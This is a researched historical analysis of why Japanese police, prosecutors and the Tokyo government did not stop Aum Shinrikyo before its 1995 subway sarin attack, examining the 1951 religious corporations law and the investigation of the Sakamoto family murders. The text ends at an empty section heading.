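# Why Japanese authorities failed to stop Aum Shinrikyo before the 1995 sarin attack

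## Aum Shinrikyo, the 1995 attack and the authorities responsible

Aum Shinrikyo ("Aum Supreme Truth") was a Japanese religious movement whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. They had already murdered a lawyer, his wife and their infant son in 1989, and had killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. Police planned to search the group's premises on 22 March, two days after the subway attack. Lawyers, neighbours and members' families had complained about Aum for years, and since November 1994 the police had held laboratory evidence of sarin in the soil near an Aum building. People in Japan still argue about why nobody stopped the group in time.

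### The group and its teaching

Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up in Kumamoto Prefecture in southern Japan and attended a school for the blind. He worked as an acupuncturist and sold medicines before he opened a yoga circle, Aum Shinsen no Kai, in February 1984. According to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's short history, *オウム真理教とは* ("What is Aum Shinrikyo?"), he benefited from a fashion for the occult, with magazines printing a photograph in which he seemed to float, and he promised followers health, supernormal powers and enlightenment. He renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. He later lectured at university festivals, where he attracted science students in particular.

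The fullest account of events inside the group is the Tokyo District Court's judgment sentencing Asahara to death, which Courts of Japan publishes with most names replaced by codes. The court distinguishes lay followers, who lived at home, from renunciants, who lived in communes, cut ties with their families, signed over all their property and pledged that Asahara would conduct their funerals. The group had about 20 renunciants in September 1986. Two years later it had between 100 and 200, along with 3,000 to 4,000 lay followers. By March 1995 the Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), which monitors groups thought to threaten public order, counted about 11,400 members and 34 sites in Japan, plus branches in New York, Bonn, Moscow and Sri Lanka.

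Lay members paid for initiations. In 1988 about thirty people who had each given a million yen or more toward a new headquarters drank Asahara's blood, which he said would speed their progress. In *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put Aum's net worth at under 430 million yen in 1989 and more than 100 billion yen, about a billion dollars, by the time of the subway attack.

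The doctrine that mattered most for the crimes was *poa*, a term from Tibetan Buddhism for sending a soul to a higher world. In rough outline, Asahara taught that a person who keeps doing evil builds up bad karma and will fall into hell, and that an enlightened master can foresee this and knows the best moment for that person to die. If the master has the person killed at that moment, the soul rises instead, which benefits the victim and earns merit for the disciple who does the killing. In a sermon on 24 September 1989, which the judgment quotes at length, Asahara conceded that ordinary people would see such an act as murder, but said the wise would see that both sides had benefited. Only the master could make this judgement, so the doctrine gave a disciple who doubted an order no grounds to refuse it. In the same sermon Asahara called *poa* the last stage of training and told followers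 to begin with gentler practices, but six weeks later he sent six of them to kill the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto.

Both the PSIA and the Senate staff treat the general election of February 1990, when Asahara and 24 followers stood and all lost, as the turning point towards violence. The dates in the judgment only partly support this, since Aum had murdered four people before the election. But the scale of the violence it planned grew afterwards, and within about two months Asahara was ordering his scientists to culture bacteria for mass killing.

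### Dates, 1984 to 22 March 1995

Most of the dates below come from the judgment and the PSIA. Three other accounts cover the complaints, the police inquiry and the press coverage: a timeline by the scholar of religion Robert Kisala in *Aum Alone in Japan* (1995); The Asahi Shimbun's interview with a retired police chief, *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025); and a review of newspaper and magazine coverage from the time by the Tokyo writer Mark Schreiber (2026).

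| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | Asahara founds the yoga circle Aum Shinsen no Kai | PSIA |
| July 1987 | The group becomes Aum Shinrikyo | PSIA |
| September 1988 | A lay follower dies during training; leaders burn the body and tell nobody | Judgment |
| February 1989 | Members strangle a follower who wants to leave and knows of that death | Judgment |
| 25 August 1989 | The Tokyo government certifies Aum as a religious corporation | Judgment |
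| 4 November 1989 | Members murder Sakamoto, his wife and their son in Yokohama | Judgment |
| 18 February 1990 | Asahara and 24 followers lose in the general election | Judgment |
| April–May 1990 | Members spray what they take to be botulinum bacteria in Tokyo and elsewhere; nobody dies | Judgment |
| October–November 1990 | Police arrest senior members over land-law offences and search Aum sites nationwide | Judgment |
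| June–July 1993 | Members spray anthrax from a Tokyo building; neighbours notice only a foul smell | Judgment |
| August 1993 | An Aum chemist makes a first small quantity of sarin | Judgment |
| September 1993 | Aum completes Satyan 7, the building meant for a sarin plant, at Kamikuishiki | Judgment |
| 9 May 1994 | Members try to kill a lawyer who helps followers leave, by putting sarin on his car | Judgment |
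| 27 June 1994 | Members release sarin near judges' housing in Matsumoto | Judgment |
| July 1994 | Residents of Kamikuishiki complain of foul smells | Kisala |
| 16 November 1994 | The police laboratory reports a breakdown product of sarin in soil from Kamikuishiki | Asahi Shimbun |
| 12 December 1994 | Members attack a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX; he dies ten days later | Judgment |
| 1 January 1995 | The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reports the soil finding | Schreiber |
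| 28 February 1995 | Members abduct Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary's office manager, in Tokyo; he dies in their hands | PSIA |
| 20 March 1995 | Members release sarin on five Tokyo subway trains | PSIA |
| 22 March 1995 | About 3,000 police search 25 Aum sites | Kisala |

### The toll of the subway attack

Five senior members each boarded a train on one of three lines that run through Kasumigaseki, the station beneath the government ministries. During rush hour they pierced plastic bags of sarin with sharpened umbrellas. According to *地下鉄サリン事件*, a Japanese Ministry of Justice sheet on the attack, Asahara meant the attack to block the police search that press reports had led him to expect.

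The death toll has risen over the years. Kisala gave 12 in 1995, and some later authors kept that number. Ten years after the attack, the sociologist Sakurai reported 12 dead and 5,500 injured. The Ministry of Justice now lists 13 killed and adds a person who died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness caused by the poisoning, for a total of 14.

The number of injured depends on who is counting and why. The ministry's "over 5,800" counts people whom the state had recognised by March 2010 under a law that pays benefits to victims of Aum's crimes, so it probably misses people who never claimed. News reports usually say more than 6,000, as ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* does. The basis of the count matters even more for the Matsumoto attack, where the judgment lists four people injured, the PSIA about 140, and the Asahi Shimbun more than 600. *地下鉄サリン事件２６年 失われる記録 "次"への備えは*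 (2021), a commentary by the public broadcaster NHK, warned that patients' records were disappearing and that nobody had an overall picture of the victims' condition, so a better figure for the subway attack is unlikely to appear now.

### Who could have acted

Japan has no national detective force like the American FBI. In *防犯設備* (2022), a Japanese magazine on security equipment, a former National Police Agency (NPA) official attributes this to a lesson the country drew from its history. Each prefecture has its own police force that conducts investigations, and the NPA coordinates these forces. The Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) is Tokyo's prefectural force, though its old name makes it sound like a national body, and it has more resources than the others.

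By late 1994, three prefectural forces each had part of the case. Kanagawa police were looking for the Sakamoto family, whose bodies nobody had found. Nagano police were investigating the Matsumoto attack. Yamanashi police covered Kamikuishiki, the village where Aum had its main compound. Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department had the people and equipment for a large search, but jurisdictional limits kept it out until the Kariya abduction.

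Four more authorities had some say:

- Prosecutors bring criminal charges, and the police expected to consult them before any large operation.
- Judges issue the warrants for compulsory searches.
- The PSIA could gather intelligence and ask for a group's dissolution under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act. It made that request against Aum only after the attack, and Public Security Intelligence Agency staff acknowledge that it failed.
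- The Tokyo Metropolitan Government had certified Aum under the Religious Corporations Law of 1951 and was its supervisor.

### What the record rests on

No official inquiry has ever examined what these bodies did. The religion journalist Shoichi Fujita points out in *オウム大量処刑にはたらいた国家意志* (2018), a research note on the executions of Aum members, that parliament set up no investigating committee and the administration created no body to study the affair as a whole. The history of the authorities' conduct therefore has to come from sources produced for other purposes.

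The trial findings are the most reliable of these sources on what Aum did and when. They are much weaker on the police, because the court had to decide whether Asahara was guilty, and the detectives' competence hardly affected that question. They are also incomplete on motive. A prosecutor who led part of the investigation told a news agency that his team concentrated on proving the outward acts and treated religious motives as secondary. Asahara's lead lawyer disputed the central finding to the end, and said there was no evidence that Asahara had given orders to Hideo Murai, the senior follower who directed much of the work and was stabbed to death in 1995.

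The Senate staff statement, published on 31 October 1995, seven months after the attack, is the source English-language writers can use most readily, but it needs to be read with care. It dates the religious corporations law to 1947 instead of 1951, and says that Asahara founded Aum in 1987, though a few paragraphs later it says he started the yoga group in 1984. The staff could not find out the outcome of his 1982 arrest for selling unregulated medicines; the judgment records a fine of 200,000 yen. Much of the text reports what unnamed Japanese experts and officials told the staff. Because their assignment was to examine weapons proliferation and threats to the United States, the staff also discuss at length a possible attack on a summit in Osaka, for which they admit they had no credible evidence.

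Researchers also interviewed Aum members in prison. A report on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office draws on the recollections of one of them, Nakagawa, who described going days without sleep in January 1995 while he destroyed chemicals after the Yomiuri story. These prisoners could describe what Aum's leaders feared and hid, but they were speaking years later, often under sentence of death and with reason to slant their accounts of their own part. They also had no direct knowledge of what the police were thinking.

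The main witness is Takashi Kakimi, who headed the NPA's Criminal Affairs Bureau from September 1993 and oversaw the Aum investigation. After retiring in 1996, he said almost nothing in public until May 2024, when he began a series of interviews with scholars and journalists. In 2025 he published *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, which rests on NPA investigation records, according to a Nippon.com review. He blames himself for "indecision". That admission deserves weight, but he is explaining his own choices thirty years later, and several of the reasons he gives (too little evidence, the MPD's late arrival) lie outside his own office. The reviewer, who covered the attack as a tabloid reporter, wished after reading the book that the police had gone in as early as November 1994.

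### Legal bars, self-restraint and hindsight

An authority may fail to act because a rule forbids it to (a legal bar) or because it chooses not to use a power it has (self-restraint). The two call for different remedies, but accounts of Aum often conflate them. The Senate staff, for instance, write that certification gave Aum "de facto immunity" from oversight and prosecution. They then say that police could investigate a religious group for crimes, but that this was close to impossible in practice because of both the law and the government's reluctance.

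In October 1990, fourteen months after Aum received its certificate, police arrested several of its leaders and searched its premises across the country, so certification cannot have been a legal bar to a search. Senior officials' remarks also suggest that the obstacle was not legal. Yukihiko Inoue, who led the MPD in 1995, told a newspaper in 2018 that investigating religious groups had been "taboo", and the deputy chief of the Tokyo prosecutors at the time spoke of a fear of being accused of religious persecution. Fujita, who collected these remarks, compares them with the experience of the villagers, parents and lawyers who had spent years bringing the authorities specific facts. The word "taboo" is also convenient for a retired chief because it spreads responsibility over a whole society.

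The law also had real gaps. No statute then made it a crime merely to produce or possess sarin, so police could not arrest anyone for that alone. The existing offence of preparing for murder partly covered this gap, and the court later convicted Asahara of it for building the sarin plant. But that offence required evidence of an intent to kill. In many of the hard cases, the authorities likewise had a power they could use only under certain conditions, and the dispute is over whether officials had met those conditions or could have met them with more effort.

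Each decision should be judged by what the officials knew at the time or could readily have learned. The strangling of February 1989, the failed germ attacks and Aum's first sarin are in the judgment because members confessed or investigators reconstructed them afterwards, and nobody should fault a detective in 1993 for not knowing of them. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that when he took up his post in September 1993, "we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization". Aum finished Satyan 7 that month, and he had no way to know what the building was for. But he could have known that Sakamoto had been acting for members' families when he vanished, and that an Aum badge had been found in his home. He could also have read Asahara's books, which were on sale, including one from 1989 in which Asahara wrote of creating a better world by force.

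By early 1995 much of the case against Aum had appeared in the press. Schreiber lists the Yomiuri report on the soil, a February article pointing out that judges hearing a suit against Aum were among the Matsumoto victims, and a January piece by the American weapons specialist Kyle Olson that warned of a gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Doubt was still reasonable. In an article about to go to press when the attack came, the journalist Andrew Marshall thought the evidence on Matsumoto pointed to Aum, but wrote that "many parts of the case against Aum still don't add up". Police officials could share that doubt, but they also had the laboratory report itself and could ask a judge for a warrant.

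## Certifying and supervising a religious corporation

Tokyo certified Aum in August 1989 under a law from 1951. The law's drafters had wanted to keep officials out of religious affairs because of what the Japanese state had done to religious groups before and during the war.

### Why the state kept its distance

The Meiji Constitution of 1889 granted freedom of belief only "within limits not prejudicial to peace and order" and compatible with people's duties as subjects. The law professor Okudaira explains in *Current Controversies on the Control of Religious Organizations in Japan* that the government could set those limits by administrative order, without going through parliament. In 1939 parliament passed a Religious Body Law, under which a group needed a licence from the Ministry of Education to gain legal personality. The ministry examined each applicant's character, structure, personnel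 and property, and many groups had to reorganise to satisfy it. State Shinto was outside this system. Officials treated it as national rites, not a religion, so they could require everyone to take part.

The government made arrests under a different statute, the Peace Preservation Law of 1925, which parliament had passed against communists and radical socialists. Mullins's *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* describes how the Special Police turned to religious groups in the 1930s, once they had the left under control. A 1941 revision extended the law to ideas disrespectful of the imperial household and its shrines. The best-known target was Omoto, a new religion with roots in Shinto. Police arrested its leaders in 1935, and the authorities then had its buildings demolished.

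In October 1945 the Allied occupation had both laws abolished. For the next six years any group could become a religious corporation by registering in the proper form. Article 20 of the new constitution, in force from 1947, guaranteed freedom of religion to all and barred religious organisations from receiving state privileges or exercising political authority. Parliament replaced the registration system with the Religious Corporations Law in 1951. The official English text, *Religious Juridical Persons Law* (1951), uses "authentication" for certification. Article 1 stated that the law's purpose was to give religious groups legal capacity so that they could own places of worship and manage their affairs. It also required officials to respect freedom of faith "in all phases of government".

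Under certification, an official again had to review a group's papers before it could register, but the official's role was much narrower than the prewar ministry's had been. In Okudaira's view, the government had "no discretion whatsoever" and could refuse only when it found formal illegalities in the papers.

### How a group obtained certification

Most groups applied to the governor of the prefecture where they had their main office. The steps were as follows:

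1. The founders wrote regulations covering the group's purpose, name, offices, officers, property, accounts and any businesses.
2. They published an outline for believers and other interested people at least a month before applying.
3. They filed the regulations with documents showing that the group was a religious organisation, that they had given public notice, that the applicant could represent the group, and that most of the future officers had agreed to serve.
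4. The governor checked whether the group was a religious organisation, whether the regulations complied with the law, and whether the founders had followed the procedure.
5. Within three months of receiving the application, the governor either certified the regulations or refused in writing, with reasons.
6. The group registered, and at that point the corporation came into existence.

A group counted as a religious organisation if its main purposes were to spread teachings, hold ceremonies and educate believers. A group applying as a single church or temple also needed a place of worship. The governor had no authority to judge whether the teachings were sensible or the founder was honest. Article 22 excluded some people from office, including minors and anyone under a sentence of imprisonment or a heavier penalty, but Asahara's 1982 conviction for selling unregulated medicines did not disqualify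 him because his sentence was a fine.

Officials had to decide from the documents. Article 14 required the governor to refuse certification if the documents left doubt about whether a group met the requirements, but only doubt about one of the three points in step 4 counted. The governor also had to hear the applicant before refusing, and could not demand that the regulations cover anything beyond the statutory list. A group that was refused could ask for a re-examination, then appeal to the Minister of Education, and could also go to court. Before refusing a second time, the governor had to consult the Religious Juridical Persons Council, a body of religious figures and scholars that advised the minister.

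### What certification brought

A certified and registered group could hold land, buildings and money in its own name. It could run businesses as long as the profits went to its own purposes, related religious bodies or public welfare work. Private creditors could not seize its registered worship buildings for most ordinary debts.

According to Mullins, the tax advantages applied mainly to those businesses. A religious corporation paid 27 per cent tax on business income, compared with 37 per cent for an ordinary company, and it could transfer up to 30 per cent of that income to its religious work before tax. On a business profit of 100 million yen, an ordinary company would owe 37 million yen, while a religious corporation that made the full transfer would owe 18.9 million (27 per cent of the remaining 70 million).

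Donations to Aum were tax-free, but the lawyer Masaki Kito, cited by Mullins, observes that they would have been tax-free for an unincorporated religious group too. This weakens the common claim that certification made Aum rich, because the property its renunciants signed over would have been untaxed either way. Certification did help with commercial income and holding property, and it gave Aum a public standing it could show to recruits and landowners.

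Certification also gave Aum something to lose. Mullins reports an argument by Kiyokazu Torii, writing in a Japanese law journal in 1996, that Aum's leaders committed their violence to keep the authorities from learning facts that could lead to the group losing its status. The dates fit this argument for the first murder, in which Aum killed a follower who knew about a concealed death. The Public Security Intelligence Agency places that murder in February 1989, a month before Aum applied to Tokyo for certification. Torii's argument explains much less about why Aum sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood or built a sarin plant, since neither hid anything.

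### Tokyo's hesitation in 1989

Okudaira gives the fullest account of the application, in a footnote that draws on a November 1995 newspaper report. Aum applied in early March 1989. The metropolitan government refused to accept the papers, citing legal defects. Aum members demonstrated in front of the government's buildings and accused the governor of a negative attitude towards the group. The governor eventually accepted the application but withheld a decision. In early June Aum sued, arguing that the delay had no basis and that the governor should issue the certificate as soon as possible. Aum received the certificate in late August.

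According to Okudaira, the governor used some of this time to consider complaints from citizens. Watanabe's *Reactions to the Aum Affair* (1997) also reports that the metropolitan government had received various complaints. Neither scholar itemises them, but officials probably heard many of the grievances that Watanabe lists from this period: renunciants, some of them minors, had cut off all contact with their families; the group pressed believers, including minors, for large gifts; and it charged very high prices for initiations, some of which it had falsely advertised.

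Officials had good reason to worry that Aum took too much money from its followers and separated children from their parents, but neither concern bore on the three points that a governor could examine. A group can do both and still spread teachings, hold ceremonies and train believers, as Aum plainly did. Watanabe concludes that no provision allowed Tokyo to refuse certification.

Officials could delay, however, and the text of the law shows how. The three-month limit ran from the day the governor received the application, so by declining to accept the papers in March the office kept the clock from starting. Once it had accepted them, it had to certify Aum or write down a reason for refusing that would survive an appeal. With Aum's lawsuit already before a court, further delay would have been hard to defend. No official's own explanation appears in either account, but the law and the lawsuit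 are enough to account for the decision. (Watanabe dates the approval to 29 August and the court that tried Asahara to 25 August. The later date may be that of the registration.)

Tokyo had one more opportunity to act, because Article 80 allowed a governor to withdraw a certificate within a year of issuing it. Anyone who knew of grounds for withdrawal could send in evidence. During that year the weekly *Sunday Mainichi* ran a seven-week series of critical articles on Aum, and the Sakamoto family disappeared. But the only ground for withdrawal was that the group had not been a religious organisation in the first place, so evidence that Aum was dangerous, even proof of a kidnapping, would not have been enough.

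It would be unfair to blame the officials for certifying Aum. They did not know that two followers were already dead, and they seem to have resisted for longer than the law allowed. A fairer question is whether they passed on the parents' complaints. Nothing in the law prevented them from telling the police or a child-welfare office, which could have investigated matters that a certifying official could not.

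### What the supervisor could demand afterwards

The governor who certified a religious corporation then supervised it, but had few means of doing so. Article 25 required the corporation to keep at its office a list of officers, an inventory of property, any balance sheet it had made, the minutes of its governing bodies and documents on its businesses. Mullins points out that it did not have to submit these records to anyone. An officer who failed to keep them, or who falsified them, faced a non-criminal fine of up to 10,000 yen, roughly 100 dollars in the mid-1990s.

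The governor had no power to enter a religious corporation's premises or make its officers answer questions. *Living in a Post-Aum World* (Kisala, 1996) describes a new power to question groups suspected of certain violations as the major addition when parliament amended the law after the attack.

The governor had one direct sanction. If a corporation misused the profits of its commercial businesses, the governor could suspend the business concerned for up to a year, after consulting the Religious Juridical Persons Council. But to use the sanction, a governor needed to know where the profits had gone, and could not ask to see the account books that recorded this. This lack of access to information was the main weakness of the system. In practice, a supervisor depended on information from complainants, journalists, the tax office or the police.

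Geography also made Aum harder to supervise. The governor of Tokyo was responsible for supervising it because its registered main office was there, but its largest compound was in Yamanashi. After the subway attack, Yamanashi's governor wanted Aum to lose its status as a religious corporation, but he had to ask the Minister of Education and the governor of Tokyo to seek the court order. By Mullins's figures, Japan had roughly 180,000 religious corporations, so even a supervisor with better powers could probably have watched only a few of them closely.

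Only a court could dissolve a corporation against its will. The governor, a public prosecutor or an interested party could apply for a dissolution order, and the court could also act on its own initiative. Article 81 listed these grounds:

- acts that clearly violated the law and did considerable harm to public welfare;
- acts that departed considerably from the purpose of a religious organisation, or a year without any activity for that purpose;
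- for groups that needed a place of worship, two years without one after losing it, with no unavoidable reason;
- more than a year without a representative officer or a substitute;
- proof, once a year had passed since certification, that the group did not qualify as a religious organisation.

Courts had used the grounds concerning inactivity a few times, but according to Okudaira, nobody had invoked those concerning wrongdoing before the 1995 case against Aum.

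### Which actions the law barred

The US Senate staff claimed that certification gave Aum "de facto immunity". The best way to test this is to consider, one at a time, the actions an authority might have wanted to take before March 1995. For this test, a missing power counts as a legal bar, because a group may refuse a supervising office's request unless a statute empowers the office to compel it.

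| Action | Legal bar? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor inspects accounts | Yes, in effect | Corporation kept records but had no duty to hand them over |
| Supervisor questions leaders | Yes, in effect | They could decline to answer |
| Supervisor enters premises | Yes, in effect | Only with the group's consent |
| Supervisor suspends a business | No | Evidence that the group had misused profits; one year at most |
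| Supervisor withdraws certification | Yes, after one year | Before that, only if the group was not a religious organisation |
| Tax office examines accounts | No | Ordinary tax law |
| Police ask a judge for a search warrant | No | Evidence of a specific offence, as for anyone |
| Police arrest members | No | Same rules as for anyone |
| Governor or prosecutor seeks dissolution | No | Clear proof of serious wrongdoing |

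The law's prohibitions all applied to the supervising authority. Two articles in its chapter of additional provisions bore on police investigations, but neither forbade them. Article 84 required public bodies to "pay special attention" to a corporation's religious characteristics and customs, and not to interfere with freedom of faith, when they taxed, investigated or inspected it. An instruction about how to investigate would have made no sense if investigation had been forbidden. Article 86 provided that nothing in the law should prevent the application of other laws when a religious organisation had acted against public welfare. Those other laws included the Penal Code and the rules on land, building safety and the treatment of children.

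The constitution gave no exemption either. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld Aum's dissolution in its *Decision upon the case where the dissolution order on the grounds provided* (1996), holding that freedom of religious acts deserves the greatest possible respect but has limits. It cited its judgment of May 1963, which had upheld the conviction of a healer whose rite had killed a patient. Throughout Aum's existence, police and prosecutors therefore had a Supreme Court ruling that a religious motive did not excuse a violent act.

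Officials could audit religious corporations and arrest their members. In 1987 the tax office closely examined the records of 1,154 religious organisations, Mullins reports, and found that 649 had under-reported their income. They had to pay more than 800 million yen in additional tax. The audits covered well under one per cent of all religious corporations, which suggests that the risk of an audit was small, but the tax office evidently had the power to examine their books. In 1990 police arrested several of Aum's senior members, including its legal adviser, over the purchase of land in the village of Namino. Between 22 March and 16 May 1995 they arrested more than 200 members, although Aum did not lose its status as a religious corporation until December.

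The police needed the same legal grounds to search a religious corporation or arrest its members as they would have needed for a company or a private household. Articles 34 and 35 of the constitution set strict rules for warrants, and a general suspicion that a group is dangerous does not meet them. Japanese police often worked around this by obtaining a warrant for a minor, easily proved offence and using it to look for evidence of a serious one. Okudaira calls the practice "notorious" and thinks it conflicts with the constitution if police use it without limit, but he notes that the Supreme Court had been reluctant to set a clear limit. A cautious police lawyer could have had doubts about such a pretext, but the same doubts would have applied to a search of a gangster's office.

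### Whether dissolution could have stopped Aum

Dissolution, seemingly the most drastic action open to the authorities, would have been of little use against an imminent attack. One difficulty was evidence. According to Madden (1997), in *The Dissolution of Aum Shinri Kyô as a Religious Corporation*, the Tokyo District Court based its order on the finding that Aum had departed from its religious purpose and endangered public welfare by setting up the sarin plant. Before the winter of 1994, a prosecutor could have offered the court the land offences, the complaints about donations and an unsolved disappearance. A legal commentary quoted by Ishizaki, in *Constitutional Issues in the Unification Church Dissolution Case*, reads the words "clearly" and "substantially" in Article 81 as requiring objective and manifest conduct. Ishizaki is arguing against the dissolution of another religious group,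 and so has reason to favour a strict reading, but the wording does suggest one. Illegal land purchases would probably not have met that standard.

Dissolution was also slow. Although the public overwhelmingly supported it and the leaders were already under arrest, the court took four months, from 30 June to 30 October 1995, to issue the order. Under Article 81, the order could not take effect during an appeal, which lasted until 19 December. At the same pace, an application filed on 2 January 1995, the day after the Yomiuri Shimbun reported on the soil at Kamikuishiki, would have produced a first ruling in early May.

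Even with a final dissolution order, the authorities would have needed a criminal investigation to seize chemicals or arrest the people handling them. The Supreme Court compared such an order to the dissolution of a company, since the group loses its legal personality and a liquidator disposes of its assets, but believers may go on meeting and worshipping.

### Obstacle or misreading

There is a good argument that the law hindered the authorities. Parliament had made religious corporations opaque to the one office responsible for them, and had knowingly left them so. In 1958 the ministry's advisory council recommended correcting what it saw as defects in the certification system. Okudaira records that every religious group except the national association of Shinto shrines opposed the changes, and the proposal failed. The only sanction between a 10,000-yen fine and dissolution was the suspension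 of a business. If Aum had been required to file annual accounts and answer questions about them, it would have had to explain, or lie about, the rapid growth in its property. Its supervisor might then have had something to give the police.

Article 84 could also have slowed detectives down. Its wording leaves it unclear whether "special attention" applied to criminal inquiries or only to inspections under laws about religious corporations, and an officer who took it seriously would have wanted firmer evidence before forcing entry to a building marked as a place of worship. Police also risked public criticism if they acted wrongly against a religious group. After the 1990 arrests, Watanabe reports, a Kumamoto citizens' group whose organisers included a university academic and a pastor listed the police raid and the arrests among its examples of human rights violations. Akira Ikeda, a scholar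 who had studied the suppression of Omoto, called Aum's treatment the worst suppression of religion since the war, though the quotation comes from one of Aum's own journals and Aum had an interest in publishing it. Officials who later described religion as a taboo for investigators had at least met this kind of criticism.

However, the risk of criticism did not legally prevent the authorities from acting, and the 1990 searches went ahead despite it. In 1995, while parliament was debating the amendment, Catholic and Protestant bodies argued in a joint statement, which Kisala reprints, that the authorities could deal with Aum adequately under the Penal Code and Articles 81 and 86 of the existing law. The churches had an interest in keeping the law as it was, and by "deal with" they meant punishing crimes that were by then known. But they were right about what the law permitted, since Article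 86 made clear that the 1951 law did not affect the criminal law.

If Tokyo had refused the certificate, Aum would have carried on as an unincorporated group, as it had since 1984. Its members could still have worshipped, run businesses and lived together at Kamikuishiki, with the land in the name of an individual or a company. Article 20 of the constitution would have protected them just as fully, because it protects believers whether or not their group is a corporation. Police would have needed the same evidence to get a warrant to enter Satyan 7.

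## Investigating the disappearance of the Sakamoto family

About ten weeks after Tokyo certified Aum, the Kanagawa police began investigating the disappearance of a Yokohama lawyer, his wife and their infant son. The lawyer had been preparing to sue Aum, and there was an Aum badge in the family's flat. The case might have given the police grounds for a warrant.

### Sakamoto's work against Aum

Tsutsumi Sakamoto was a 33-year-old lawyer at the Yokohama Law Office. The 2002 judgment that sentenced one of his killers, Tomomitsu Niimi, to death, published by Courts of Japan, describes Sakamoto's dealings with Aum. After a renunciant's family came to him for advice, he began trying to get renunciants back to their parents. Around July 1989, he and several colleagues formed a group of lawyers to represent people harmed by Aum. In late October, the parents founded their own association, which campaigned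 alongside the lawyers.

In *30 Years After Sarin Attack* (Ishihama, 2025), Sakamoto's colleague Shuichi Kojima says Sakamoto accepted that the law guaranteed freedom of religion but thought no religion was free to make people unhappy. Sakamoto met Aum's leaders and meant to expose illegal conduct, such as forcing followers to donate everything they owned. Shizue Takahashi, whose husband died in the subway attack, writes that Sakamoto was preparing a lawsuit to recover members' children when Aum killed him.

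Such a lawsuit threatened Aum's supply of labour and money as it prepared for the coming general election, for which it had set up a political party in August. In October the *Sunday Mainichi* began its critical series, which questioned Aum's certification. According to the court, Asahara believed that Sakamoto and the parents were behind this coverage, and sent followers, including a lawyer, to protest. Sakamoto told them that renunciants must go home at once if their parents asked, and that he would pursue the matter thoroughly. Asahara decided that Sakamoto would damage the election campaign and ordered his death, calling it *poa*.

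The Supreme Court of Japan upheld the death sentence on another of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, and found that they had acted solely to protect the organisation from a lawyer doing legitimate work. Aum's leaders may have had another reason to fear a lawsuit. They were hiding a follower's death and the murder of a witness to it, and a court could have called other renunciants to testify.

### The murders of 4 November 1989

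Asahara sent six men: Niimi, Okazaki, Hideo Murai, Kiyohide Hayakawa, Tomomasa Nakagawa and Satoru Hashimoto. They first planned to attack only Sakamoto. The Japan Times' *The Asahara trial counsel takes aim at Okazaki testimony* (1997) reports Okazaki's testimony that they would knock him down in the street on his way home from work on 3 November and give him an injection. But 3 November is a public holiday in Japan. The Japan Times' *The Asahara trial attack on Sakamoto detailed* (1997) describes how two men watched the nearest station while four waited in the street, keeping in touch by radio. After about five hours they gave up. Okazaki telephoned the flat, got no answer, and went to look at it. He found the door unlocked.

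At about three in the morning the six men went in and killed Sakamoto, his wife Satoko and their 14-month-old son Tatsuhiko, who had all been asleep. They buried the bodies separately in the mountains of Niigata, Toyama and Nagano, which had three different police forces. If someone had found one of the graves, local detectives might not have connected it with a family missing from Yokohama.

### What the police had to go on

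When Sakamoto did not appear at the office or at a scheduled meeting, Kojima went to the flat. He found dirty dishes in the sink, Sakamoto's glasses and wallet, and the couple's baby carrier. Even a man leaving home suddenly because of debts or a quarrel would hardly go without his glasses and money, or take a small child without the carrier.

Kojima mentions no broken lock and no signs of a fight. The killers did not need to force the door, and they strangled the parents and smothered the child, which would have left much less blood than a stabbing. But they took bed sheets and burned them, so a careful inventory of the bedroom might have shown that something was missing.

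On 8 November, four days after the murders, Sakamoto's mother Sachiyo telephoned Kojima. She had found a pin badge in the flat that showed a figure who seemed to be dancing. Kojima searched Sakamoto's papers at the office and found an Aum pamphlet with what looked like the same symbol. From then on, he said, he was convinced that Aum was responsible.

The badge was good evidence, but it did not prove Kojima right. Sakamoto represented members' families, and one of them could have given him a badge or dropped one on a visit. Relatives and colleagues had also been in the flat, so a defence lawyer could have asked whether one of them had left it there. But the police could have tested these explanations by asking the families and colleagues about the badge, and by asking Aum who owned such badges and whether any were missing.

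Aum's motive was just as easy to find. Sakamoto's colleagues knew about his confrontation with Aum's representatives, and the press covered the wider dispute heavily. On 11 October, TV Asahi broadcast the first part of what its producers intended as a four-week series criticising Aum. Asahara appeared in person, under a title about a father suing him for the return of a son. The episode led the programme to devote 17 minutes to a correction. *宗教と報道に関する一考察* ("A Study of Religion and Reporting"; Murakami et al., 2019), which draws on interviews with 110 reporters from the period, opens with this episode. Anyone following the dispute that month could see that Aum took hostile coverage very seriously and fought it.

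### The TBS interview

Sakamoto had also recorded an interview about Aum for an afternoon programme on TBS, the Tokyo Broadcasting System. According to the blog Dorama World (2025), which summarises an interview with a former TBS announcer, the programme's staff showed Aum the recording on 26 October, nine days before Sakamoto's death, without telling him. Aum pressed TBS to drop the interview, and it never aired.

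TBS did not admit this until 1996, when its president, Hirozo Isozaki, told parliament that senior Aum members had seen the tape. He announced his resignation about a week later. The South China Morning Post's *Isozaki resigns over cult* adds that prosecutors believed Asahara ordered the murder after learning of the interview. The court in Niimi's case described the motive more broadly. Its summary of the events leading to the murders covers the magazine series, other hostile reports and Sakamoto's defiance of Aum's representatives, but does not single out the tape. Asahara had several reasons to want Sakamoto silenced, and he might well have given the order without seeing the tape.

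The tape could still have helped detectives a great deal in November 1989. It would have shown that, shortly before the family vanished, Aum's leaders had learned what Sakamoto meant to say about them on television and had worked to stop the broadcast. The TBS staff who knew this had an obvious duty to tell the police and bear most of the blame for the lost lead. But detectives retracing Sakamoto's last two weeks also had good reason to visit every journalist he had spoken to, and they would have had reason to ask why a broadcaster had recorded an interview with him and then dropped it.

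### A disappearance or a crime

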